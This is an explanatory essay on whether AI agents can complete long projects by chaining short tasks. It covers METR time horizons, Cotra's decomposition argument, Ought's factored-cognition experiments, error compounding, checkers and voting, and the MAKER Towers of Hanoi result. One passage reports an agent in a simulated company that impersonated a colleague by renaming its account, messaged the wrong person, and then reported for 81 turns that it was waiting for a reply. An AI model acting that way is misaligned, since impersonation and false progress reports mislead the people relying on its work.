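# Can AI do long tasks by chaining short ones?

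## What does it mean to say that long tasks are chains of short ones?

Decomposition means splitting a task into steps whose results someone can combine into the whole. Companies, armies and research institutes all work this way. The idea matters especially for AI, because AI systems succeed at many tasks that take a skilled person hours or days, but they succeed less often as tasks get longer. If a project of several months is only a chain of short tasks, then an AI that can do the short tasks, together with some way of passing work from one to the next, has most of what the project needs. If the project is more than that, AI could keep getting better at short tasks for years without becoming able to do long ones.

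AI researchers mostly measure a task's length by how long it takes a competent person, so a one-hour task may take a machine more or less than an hour.

### t-AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A yes-or-no threshold became less useful as models caught up with people at some of that work but not the rest, and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested a sliding scale in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The time limit applies only to the experts. The AI may run for any length of time and in any number of copies, since Ngo expected that a system able to do a task at all could nearly always do it with a negligible share of the world's computing power.

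| t | What a t-AGI would have to do better than most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | answer trivia, recognise objects in pictures, tell whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | answer questions about a short passage, look up a fact, blur an image in Photoshop |
| 1 hour | sit exams, write short articles, diagnose patients, give legal opinions |
| 1 day | review scientific papers, negotiate business deals, develop a new app |
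| 1 month | found a startup, supervise a large project, write a new operating system |
| 1 year | basically everything |

The scale stops at a year. Some projects have taken people far longer, and Ngo's example is the proof of Fermat's last theorem. Ngo claims in one sentence, without an argument, that people can almost always break such projects into subtasks that don't need the full global context, though having it often helps. This implies that past some length, longer tasks bring no new kind of difficulty, because a low-context worker, who does one step and knows about the rest only from a note, could do a share of the project. The definition doesn't fix that length at a year. If it were a month or two weeks, an AI that could do tasks of that length would need almost no further improvement to do longer ones.

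Ngo's reasons for expecting long tasks to be hard for AI also concern single, unbroken episodes. The longer an episode runs, the further it drifts from anything in the model's training, and training on long episodes takes more computing power and yields less data. A project split into shorter episodes largely avoids these problems.

One commenter on the post objected that measuring tasks by how long they take humans groups together very different kinds of work. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) might each take a month. The commenter expected language models to manage the summary soon, partly because the book could be divided among many readers, but never to manage the invention, which requires a month of developing concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo replied that a good month-long summary also requires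 exploring a web of concepts, but conceded that models would not master all one-month tasks at once, only closer together than one would otherwise expect. The debate over how to measure tasks therefore included, from the beginning, a dispute over whether long tasks can be split into short ones.

### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, turned the human clock into a measurement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, credit Ngo with the idea. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and paid skilled professionals to do most of them against a clock. At the short end, someone picks out which of four files is a shell script (three seconds). Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to go by, took 56 minutes, and making a financial simulation run thirty times faster took eight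 hours. AI systems then attempted the same tasks several times each, and the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the AI's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. A time horizon is therefore the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that an AI will succeed half the time. The curve also gives horizons for other success rates. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. With a ratio of five, the formula gives an agent with a ten-hour horizon about an 88% chance at a one-hour task. That is respectable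 for a single task but worrying when a project contains hundreds of them.

A ten-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people ten hours, though it is often misread as the time an AI works on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations, so a long run is often a sign of trouble. Human working time describes how demanding the task is, while running time also depends on the agent's speed and mistakes.

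A set of independent short tasks also doesn't count as a long task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. Its idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a study of where agents break down, makes a similar distinction in its experiments. It lengthens some tasks in depth, by inserting subtasks that even a perfect agent could not skip, and others in breadth, by bundling independent tasks together. Nobody disputes that bundled tasks reduce to short ones, since they are built from them. The dispute is about the other long tasks, and METR tries to include only those.

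METR also measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. This is a weakness for most purposes, since most professionals know their own projects, but it suits decomposition, because a worker who picks up one step of a long chain is also new to the project.

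A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third, never succeeded at another third and sometimes succeeded at the rest, so retrying would rescue only some steps. Horizons also vary by field. In a later METR note on their limits, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors puts them 40 to 100 times lower for using a computer by sight than for software. Nor are equal proportional gains in horizon equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data and found that human time hardly predicts difficulty for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are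 tenfold gains.

In early 2025 the leading model, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the update's finding that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is still doubling about every 3.6 months. The figures for how long the longest tasks take people are now mostly estimates, because hardly anyone pays several experts to spend weeks on the same task.

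### The machinery around a model

A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. A decision from the first day of a project, or the reason for rejecting an approach, affects what the model writes next only if it is still in that window or has been put back there. A long task doesn't necessarily need a long window. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, notes that software can keep summarising and discarding text as the work goes on, at some risk to correctness.

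That software, the scaffold, gives the model tools, stores its notes, starts new sessions and assigns steps. An agent is a model running in a scaffold that lets it take one action after another towards a goal. Strictly, a time horizon is a property of the agent and not of the model alone, because the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold. *The Horizon Gap* argues that in many cases the scaffold is the binding constraint.

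*OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a simple example. The scaffold first has a model split a request into an ordered list of subtasks. A model then works through them one at a time, with the original request as the overall aim. Each later subtask inherits the state of the work so far, but not the full record of how earlier ones went, and a final stage combines the partial results. This passing on of state, or handover, is where a chain differs most from a single worker with a good memory. The next session has to rediscover anything the handover leaves out, or do without it.

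A chain also needs a checker to decide whether a step came out right. The checker may be a suite of automatic tests, a proof assistant (a program that verifies every line of a formal proof), a second model or a person. At a human checkpoint, a person reviews the work before it continues and can also correct it or send the whole project in another direction. This makes human checkpoints powerful, but if an engineer redirects the agents every hour, we learn less from the finished project about what the agents could have done alone. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human, according to its note on limits.

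### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made the most explicit recent case for treating long projects as chains of short tasks, and began it by admitting that a forecast had been wrong. In January 2026 Cotra had predicted that the best software time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Agents had also by then written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the specifications were unusually exact, but a horizon of half a day gave little reason to expect agents to complete projects that long.

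Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains the gap by considering progressively longer tasks and asking how well people could divide the work at each length.

An hour's task, such as debugging one failing test, would be hopeless to split by giving the print statement to one person and the error message to another, because the right next move depends on everything that came before it. A day's task, such as building a simple browser game, has recognisable parts, but they depend on each other. The game logic needs something from the graphics, and handling the player's input means changing the main loop. One person making all the small decisions would probably still finish soonest. A month's project may benefit from a design document and a list of tickets, and one colleague can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory panel. Work that would take one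 person years nearly always goes to a team, which divides it into milestones.

Human work seems to get easier to split as it gets longer. Cotra suggests that very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour, though a mathematician's work on a hard conjecture may be an exception. Most big software projects look more like a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each, much as an arithmetic test with a hundred questions is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each.

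If an extreme version of this idea is true, agents that can consistently do tasks of about 80 hours, or two working weeks, should be able to make continuous progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would spend their two weeks working out how to divide up the current goal, and other agents would carry out the pieces. All of them would keep records good enough that no agent ever needed to keep track of the whole project. Ngo's remark about Fermat makes the same point with a threshold of a year instead of two weeks.

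Cotra thinks it probably won't fully work. Even when a project is meticulously tracked, she says, people rely on an intuitive sense of the bigger picture that isn't recorded in the tickets. And dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that sense to carry it out might itself take two months. This second doubt is more serious than its brief mention suggests, because two months is over 300 working hours, about four times the proposed threshold. Agents that could do every piece still couldn't divide up the project, unless the planning itself can be split into shorter tasks. Cotra also notes that agents are cheap and very patient, and can do far more documentation and project management than human teams tolerate. That could make the scheme work "surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software projects".

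Cotra's examples tend to hide a gap in the argument. They mostly concern whether several people could work at the same time, while a chain only requires that they can work one after another. A task may allow one but not the other. Several people can't usefully debug one test in parallel, but a second person might well take over halfway, given good notes on what the first had tried. Human teams finish year-long projects, but their members stay for months, talk daily and learn the project as they go. Their success shows that the work can be divided among people who share a great deal of context. It is much weaker evidence that the work can be divided among strangers who read a page of notes and leave after two weeks.

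The condition in Cotra's argument is also stricter than it sounds, since "consistently" means succeeding more than half the time. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is a working week, already half of the 80 hours, but if the old fivefold ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, its 80% horizon is closer to a single working day. Horizons on everyday work may be shorter still. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively, on real tasks.

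Cotra's post also reports a colleague's conjecture that team time, the calendar time a large team needs to finish a task, may track the task's intrinsic difficulty better than solo time does. A related proposal is the decomposed time horizon. This is the shortest time T for which people who each work for T and are then replaced could together match what the AI achieves.

### Four claims in one

"Long tasks are chains of short ones" can mean at least four things, and people often treat an argument for one as if it supported the others.

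It can mean that a long project can be broken into short steps, with a dependency graph showing which must come before which, so that workers with little context could finish the project by doing each step properly. This is a claim about the work, and whether it is true doesn't depend on AI. *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, an essay on forecasting, gives a reason to doubt it. The essay argues that some high-level skills are used a little at a time throughout the working day and never appear as an item on a to-do list. If so, a team could complete every task on its list and still not achieve the project's purpose.

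Whether the AI can find that decomposition is a separate question. Nearly every task can be decomposed in hindsight. Any finished program is the sum of edits that took about a minute each, but nobody had the list of edits at the start, and making it was most of the job. Cotra's two-month estimate is relevant here, and the judgment tasks in METR's November update may be too. Models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and according to Faisal none was good enough, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close. Designing an evaluation isn't the same as planning a project, but both require judging what is worth doing before any test can confirm it.

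The agents also have to do the steps reliably enough, because errors compound along a chain unless something catches them. Success rates for isolated steps can overstate how reliably agents complete the whole chain. In robotics, where a later movement depends on how an earlier one left the objects, *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that subtasks that succeed separately don't automatically succeed when combined. Its system completed 88 of 100 household-scale and similar long activities at least once, but only 11 on all ten attempts.

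The last consideration is cost, which Ngo's definition sets aside. With an unlimited budget, a weak form of the claim is easy to satisfy wherever a good checker exists, because agents can attempt each step a thousand times and keep whatever passes. But planning, writing and reading handovers, checking results and redoing failed steps all take work that a single person with the whole project in mind would mostly avoid. If the chain costs more in total than that person would charge, nobody has a reason to use it, even though the decomposition exists. Cheap agents make chaining more competitive, but how much depends on how fast the overhead grows as the steps get shorter.

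Experiments in which people worked in short, separate shifts involved no AI, so they are evidence only about whether good decompositions exist. The only evidence on whether agents can find those decompositions and carry out the steps at an acceptable cost comes from the projects that agents have attempted and how much help they had.

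## What happened when people had to work in short, separate pieces?

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that a group can do hard thinking even if each member sees only a small piece of the problem. In ordinary division of labour, an engineer designing a battery still knows that it's for a car, but in factored cognition, people should be able to solve pieces of a physics problem without having seen the whole problem or even knowing that it's about physics. They can combine what they understand only by writing to each other. Ought, a nonprofit research lab, tested the idea on people between 2018 and 2020.

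### A tree of questions

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), gave the idea its purest form in 2016. Suppose that a man called Hugh has a question-answering machine, and that the machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano named this HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". As a formula:

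$$\text{HCH}(q) = \text{Hugh}(q, \text{HCH})$$

The recursion in the definition never ends, so any real version needs a limit. In Ought's design, each question came with a budget, which a worker could use or divide among subquestions.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) includes a practice question that makes a good small tree: how many cells are there in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a frog about 8 millimetres long? Ought's split was to divide the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. Continued one level further, with rough numbers, the tree might look like this:

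- How many cells are in the frog? *48 ÷ 0.000008, or about 6 million.*
  - What is the frog's volume in cubic millimetres? *Half of 96, so 48.*
    - How big is a box that just holds the frog? *8 × 4 × 3, so 96.*
    - How much of such a box does a frog fill? *About half.*
  - What is the volume of one cell in cubic millimetres? *0.02 cubed, or 0.000008.*
    - How wide is a typical animal cell in millimetres? *About 0.02.*

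The person who answers the last question doesn't need to know that the problem involves a frog. But if that person answers 0.01 instead of 0.02, the final answer will be eight times too large, and the person at the top, who sees only two volumes, has no obvious way to notice the error.

Trees like this can do a lot of work. If every worker asks two subquestions and the tree goes ten levels down, it contains 2,047 people, and at 15 minutes each they put in about 512 hours, or three months of full-time work. Given rules to follow, they can also carry out any algorithm. Nobody knows whether people with 15 minutes each can come up with the right algorithm. Ought's researchers expected particular trouble with exercises from the middle of a maths textbook, because a reader normally learns to solve those by working through many easier ones and forming concepts along the way.

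Christiano wanted to use the tree to train AI, since it's much easier to collect examples of what a person does in ten minutes than in ten years. A model would learn to imitate the whole tree's answers, copies of that model would do the work in a new tree, and the cycle would repeat. The tree could be very inefficient because the model would replace it, whereas anyone who chains agents to finish a project has to pay for every step.

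### Ten minutes each

Ought (2018) began with a simpler arrangement, a relay. Each programmer worked for ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both a mathematical idea and a working program. The next programmer then took over the code and a shared document of notes. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts at 40 problems, working for about 47 hours altogether, and solved four of the problems.

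The success rate of four out of forty is weak evidence of what a well-staffed relay could do. The average problem got only seven turns, or 70 minutes. Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes working alone, so many of the problems may have run out of players. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles under any conditions, and there was no control group working alone.

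The longest chain had 41 players and ran for nearly seven hours, but one wrong line of code was still there at the end. A ten-minute turn wasn't long enough to both understand the program and find the mistake. One player recalled spending an entire turn reading a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a specific next task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which could be done without understanding the whole puzzle.

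A little arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Suppose a job needs W minutes of productive work, each turn lasts T minutes, and catching up takes r of them. The number of turns is then

$$N = \frac{W}{T - r}$$

If people work in ten-minute turns and spend six minutes of each turn reading, an hour of productive work takes 15 turns, or two and a half hours. With nine minutes of reading it takes ten hours, and with ten the work never gets done. Catching up also tends to take longer as notes pile up, so a chain can start well and then stall. Ought's players responded by tidying the notes for the next person, writing tests for subproblems and keeping a list of next steps. Ought thought these habits helped, but didn't believe it had learned anything substantial about which strategies were best.

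### Ninety seconds each

The relay split the time among players, who decided how to use it. Ought's other trials in 2018 required people to break a question into a tree of smaller ones, and each person saw little beyond their own question. Seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations took part in each of seven one-hour sessions. Nearly all the sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, and participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long, so they finished only a few.

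Ought blamed some of this on the time limit, which made people frantic, and planned to replace it with a limit on how many characters they could read and write. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition looked "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident the participants could learn to answer SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but suspected the trials hadn't yet reached the really hard part.

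### From doing the work to judging it

In 2019 Ought switched from asking groups to produce answers to asking them to evaluate answers, because any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subtasks and because checking is often easier than doing, as with a finished Sudoku. In the new game, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of an album while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was honest while the other tried to mislead the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question started a new round, in which a different judge had to choose between two expert answers.

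These trees also became unmanageable. One ran for more than two months, with 22 people completing 195 assignments across 42 subquestions, and still produced no answer to the top-level question. Ought then had the experts agree on a single branch to explore, and acknowledged that it hadn't shown the method to be reliable.

Ought had also hoped that good ways of splitting questions would emerge as people played. They didn't, and Ought concluded that a few people would have to concentrate on the problem for long stretches rather than work on it now and then. This is awkward for factored cognition because working out how to split the work was a job that Ought couldn't split. Cotra's worry about how long it takes to divide up a big project is the same difficulty on a larger scale.

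The last and most careful trial, Ought (2020), used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, and built an argument for the claim out of subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed. The data cover 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

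| What the judges had to go on | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 69% | 42% | 91% |

These figures overstate how well the method worked. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates and where it set the pass mark. Ought chose those settings for each row after seeing the data. For the fullest arguments, the chosen rule came close to letting the most sceptical judge decide. With a more ordinary rule, accuracy on the same arguments fell to 59%, which coin tosses would reach about one time in eight. The trial also couldn't show that adding subclaims helped.

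One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", so the claim looked fine on that evidence. The full review showed that they were older, since one was a college graduate, but the clues were scattered across the text and no short quotation could correct the wrong impression. Judges were also bad at noticing missing evidence, because it's hard to spot a gap when you don't know what the rest of the argument should contain. Missing evidence contributed to eight of the nine false claims that got through under one setting.

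Ought expected larger trees to help, but a 2023 experiment at New York University suggests a different remedy. Its judges also saw only excerpts of a story, but each followed an entire debate between two people who had read it. Most of the debaters were students with debating experience. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time. The texts and questions were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a judge may need to see very little of the source, as long as one person follows the whole argument.

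### Work that someone has already split

Results from paid online work are more encouraging, largely because someone divided up the tasks in advance. In *Break It Down* (2015), Justin Cheng and colleagues gave people arithmetic, sorting and transcription tasks, either whole or in tiny pieces. The pieces took longer in total but produced better work, and people seemed to cope better with interruptions. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Daniela Retelny and colleagues hired freelance professionals and used software to guide them through a planned sequence of jobs and handovers. These teams needed about half the working time of teams that organised themselves.

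So splitting can improve quality, and a good plan can save time. But there is an obvious way to split up sorting a list, and the freelancers were specialists doing substantial jobs within a plan designed for them. Ought's participants had a harder problem, because they had to work out how to split the task as well as do the pieces.

Early attempts to automate this used fixed trees as well. Ought trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to break trivia questions into web searches, and the system answered about 30% of the questions correctly. In 2021 OpenAI had a version of GPT-3 summarise books by summarising short passages, then repeatedly summarising the summaries until one was left. Readers rated about one in twenty of the results as highly as the average human summary. Later models could take in a whole book at once, and fixed trees largely gave way to scaffolds in which agents split a task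 as they go.

### Can short-lived workers learn a new subject?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the problem was more fundamental than inexperienced players and short sessions. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which prints his objections with Christiano's replies, describes a worker who knows only arithmetic, is bright enough to understand algebra by evening, and then disappears. Yudkowsky doubted that a series of copies of this worker could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives without writing them all out.

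Yudkowsky picked the example because no everyday comparison is enough to understand it. You can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but designing this method takes real mathematical understanding, which nobody who knows only arithmetic can acquire in a day. Even if a predecessor leaves a superb calculus textbook, the next worker will run out of time partway through it, so r is larger than T in the relay formula.

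The workers might instead follow written rules that they don't understand, as a clerk could carry out a computer program by hand. The group could then produce the method, but only if someone had already written the necessary reasoning into the rules. Yudkowsky was mainly worried about safety, because well-meaning workers can't steer a process that none of them understands. For long projects, the doubt about whether the group could do the work is serious even without the safety concern.

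Christiano answered that no single person has to hold all the knowledge. Suppose a theory says that the world satisfies two conditions. One person can be responsible for the first condition and another for the second, and a third can ask them both questions without mastering either. Christiano argued that anything people can formalise, including calculus, can be divided up this way. Working through the formal steps leads to the same conclusion as intuition, but more slowly.

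This is a good reply to the claim that such work is impossible. But replacing a mathematician's intuition with explicit formal steps could enormously increase the amount of work. Christiano also granted that some skills may exist only in a trained brain, in which case the group has to redevelop them from scratch.

In the comments, Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The commenter on the other side conceded that they plausibly could. Catching up might take a day or two, which leaves most of the week for new work. But this commenter doubted that any number of scientists with ten minutes each could do it without becoming clerks. Another commenter feared that on creative problems, catching up might take the whole week. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how much time each worker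 needs.

In 2018, Christiano predicted good demonstrations on tasks of this kind within one or two years, with the harder tasks only partly worked out. When someone checked two years later, he reported reasonable progress on easier physics questions, but much slower progress than he had hoped. This is some evidence against his optimism, though it doesn't establish Yudkowsky's claim. Ought's trials don't settle the matter either, because their turns lasted from 90 seconds to ten minutes and none of them tested workers who stayed for a week. Even a commenter who accepted week-long shifts expected trouble with turns that short.

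AI agents also differ from Ought's volunteers in ways that make r smaller. A model can read a ten-page handover in seconds, and it already learned calculus in training, so it doesn't need to spend its session on the textbook. But it can't have learned what the project itself discovers, such as the concepts behind a new kind of lidar. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to those discoveries if they only make sense together and take longer than one session to absorb.

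## How do errors add up along a chain, and what stops them?

A worker with plenty of time for a step can still get it wrong. Suppose that a project is a chain of n steps, that each step comes out right with probability p regardless of the others, and that a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of finishing the project is then

$$P_{\text{chain}} = p^n$$

At p = 0.99, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

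The same formula gives the longest chain that a worker can complete at a chosen success rate s:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With 99% accuracy per step, a chain can run for 69 steps and still have an even chance of success. With 99.9%, it can run for 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress, because this gain looks trivial on a test of single steps but makes the chain ten times longer.

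Agents often notice and repair their own mistakes, so it is too pessimistic to assume that every error is fatal. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of their errors in runs that succeeded and 37.8% in runs that failed. Some of that difference may arise because easy tasks produce errors that are easy to fix. But even if agents repaired 70% of all their errors, at p = 0.99 the 100-step chain would still succeed only 74% of the time, and the 1,000-step chain only 5%.

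### Checking each step

Now put a checker after every step. Suppose that it catches a share d of the wrong results, never rejects a right one, and sends whatever it rejects back for a fresh attempt. An attempt can end in three ways:

- The result is right and the checker accepts it, with probability p.
- The result is wrong and the checker misses it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d).
- The result is wrong and the checker catches it, with probability (1 − p)d, and the step starts again.

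Only accepted results enter the chain, so the error rate that matters is the share of accepted results that are wrong:

$$e = \frac{(1-p)(1-d)}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

With p = 0.99 and d = 0.95, this is about one error in 2,000 steps. The 100-step chain now succeeds 95% of the time and the 1,000-step chain 60%. The retries add only about 1% to the work, although the checking adds work too.

The steps of a real project are usually less reliable than this. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an 88% chance of completing a one-hour task, so it would complete a hundred of them in a row about three times in a million. With a checker that catches 95% of errors, it would succeed about half the time, if the errors are independent.

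A checker can also be too strict. If it also rejects half of the right results, the agents need twice as many attempts, and the error rate among accepted results doubles because the wrong results it accepts are now mixed with half as many right ones. The 1,000-step chain's chance of success drops to 36%. Longer chains also need better checkers. For a million-step chain to have a 90% chance of success at p = 0.99, the checker would have to catch about 99.999% of the errors.

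Agents often have evidence that would expose an error but don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs, using a language model to trace each failure to its source. The typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Since every run in the sample had failed, these figures don't show how often checking works. They suggest that a warning is of little use unless the software forces someone to deal with it.

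In another example from the same paper, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent changed the name on its account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A simple check of who received the message would have caught the mistake.

### Voting

Many steps have no separate checker. An alternative is to ask the model for the same step repeatedly, counting each answer as a vote, until one answer leads every other by k votes.

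To see how well this works, take the worst case, in which all the wrong answers are identical. Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

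$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At p = 0.99, the odds that a single answer is correct are 99 to 1. A lead of two raises them to 9,801 to 1, a lead of three to about 970,000 to 1, and a lead of four to about 96 million to 1. Over roughly a million steps, a lead of three results in about one expected error, and the chain succeeds 34% of the time. A lead of four reduces the expected errors to about 0.01, and the chain succeeds 99% of the time.

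| Method, at p = 0.99 | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
| Checker that catches 95% of errors | 95% | 60% | practically never |
| Voting, lead of 2 | 99% | 90% | practically never |
| Voting, lead of 3 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 34% |
| Voting, lead of 4 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99% |

Most votes agree, so reaching a lead of four votes takes only about 4.1 answers on average. Each additional vote required for the lead allows a chain about a hundred times longer.

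Voting depends on the right answer being more common than any wrong one. If agents are right 40% of the time and otherwise all give the same wrong answer, requiring the winning answer to lead by four votes lowers their success rate to about 16%. The software also has to tell when two answers agree. That is easy for a move in a puzzle, but two correct versions of a program almost never match line by line.

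### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested voting on a chain of over a million steps. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so their 20 disks required 1,048,575. In earlier experiments by other researchers, single models reliably solved the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but their success rate collapsed with more disks.

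MAKER used separate agents for each move. Each agent saw the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but no earlier history. It replied with its move and the resulting position. At least three agents answered for each move, and the first answer to lead by three votes won. The software then passed that answer to the agents handling the next move.

MAKER also discarded suspicious answers before counting votes. If an answer ran over 750 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) or had the wrong format, the system asked again. Long answers tended to come from agents whose reasoning had become confused and repetitive. Roughly one in ten answers above about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with something like one in a thousand shorter answers. The filter also rejected any position in which a disk was missing or appeared twice, so it was partly an ordinary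 checker.

The agents all ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model. The researchers chose it after testing several models on a sample of moves and estimating which would finish the puzzle at the lowest cost. A lead of three was enough because the model's error rate was below the 1% used in the examples above. By the voting formula, a lead of three gives a 95% chance of getting a million moves right if fewer than about 0.36% of answers are wrong. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error, in a run that needed more than three million answers. The researchers estimated that using the small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered.

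Giving each agent a single move also kept the cost of voting down. If an agent returned m moves at once, all of them would have to be right for its vote to help. That would multiply the cost by roughly 1/p^(m−1), where p is the chance of getting one move right. At p = 0.99, ten moves at a time would cost about 9% more than single moves, a hundred would cost 2.7 times as much, and a thousand about 23,000 times as much.

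MAKER received the whole plan in advance. Every agent's instructions included a rule that solves the puzzle: if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The researchers also decided what counted as a step and how to write down the position. They knew the correct move at every step, so they could measure the error rate before committing to the full run. Cognizant's announcement of the result, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes the system as focusing on "flawless execution of a known plan".

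The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle almost instantly. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a very long procedure, and MAKER is strong evidence that they can when the steps are small and someone has already found them. It is not evidence that agents can work out the steps themselves. In a smaller experiment, agents voted on how to split multiplication problems as well as on the answers. They scored 100% on pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% on pairs of six-digit numbers. But people have known how to split up multiplication for centuries, and textbooks in the models' training data explain it, so this result is weak evidence that agents can find the steps for an unfamiliar problem.

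### What models do after their own mistakes

MAKER's agents never saw earlier agents' wrong answers. This gave them an advantage over an agent that does the whole job in one session, because p changes over a long session.

Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task that requires no planning. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any working, even the best of one group of models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers alone and at adding pairs of numbers alone. The errors came from having to keep track of the total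 as well.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the session went on, partly because the text was getting longer. To test whether the models' own mistakes also mattered, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier part of the session so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another mistake. They call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

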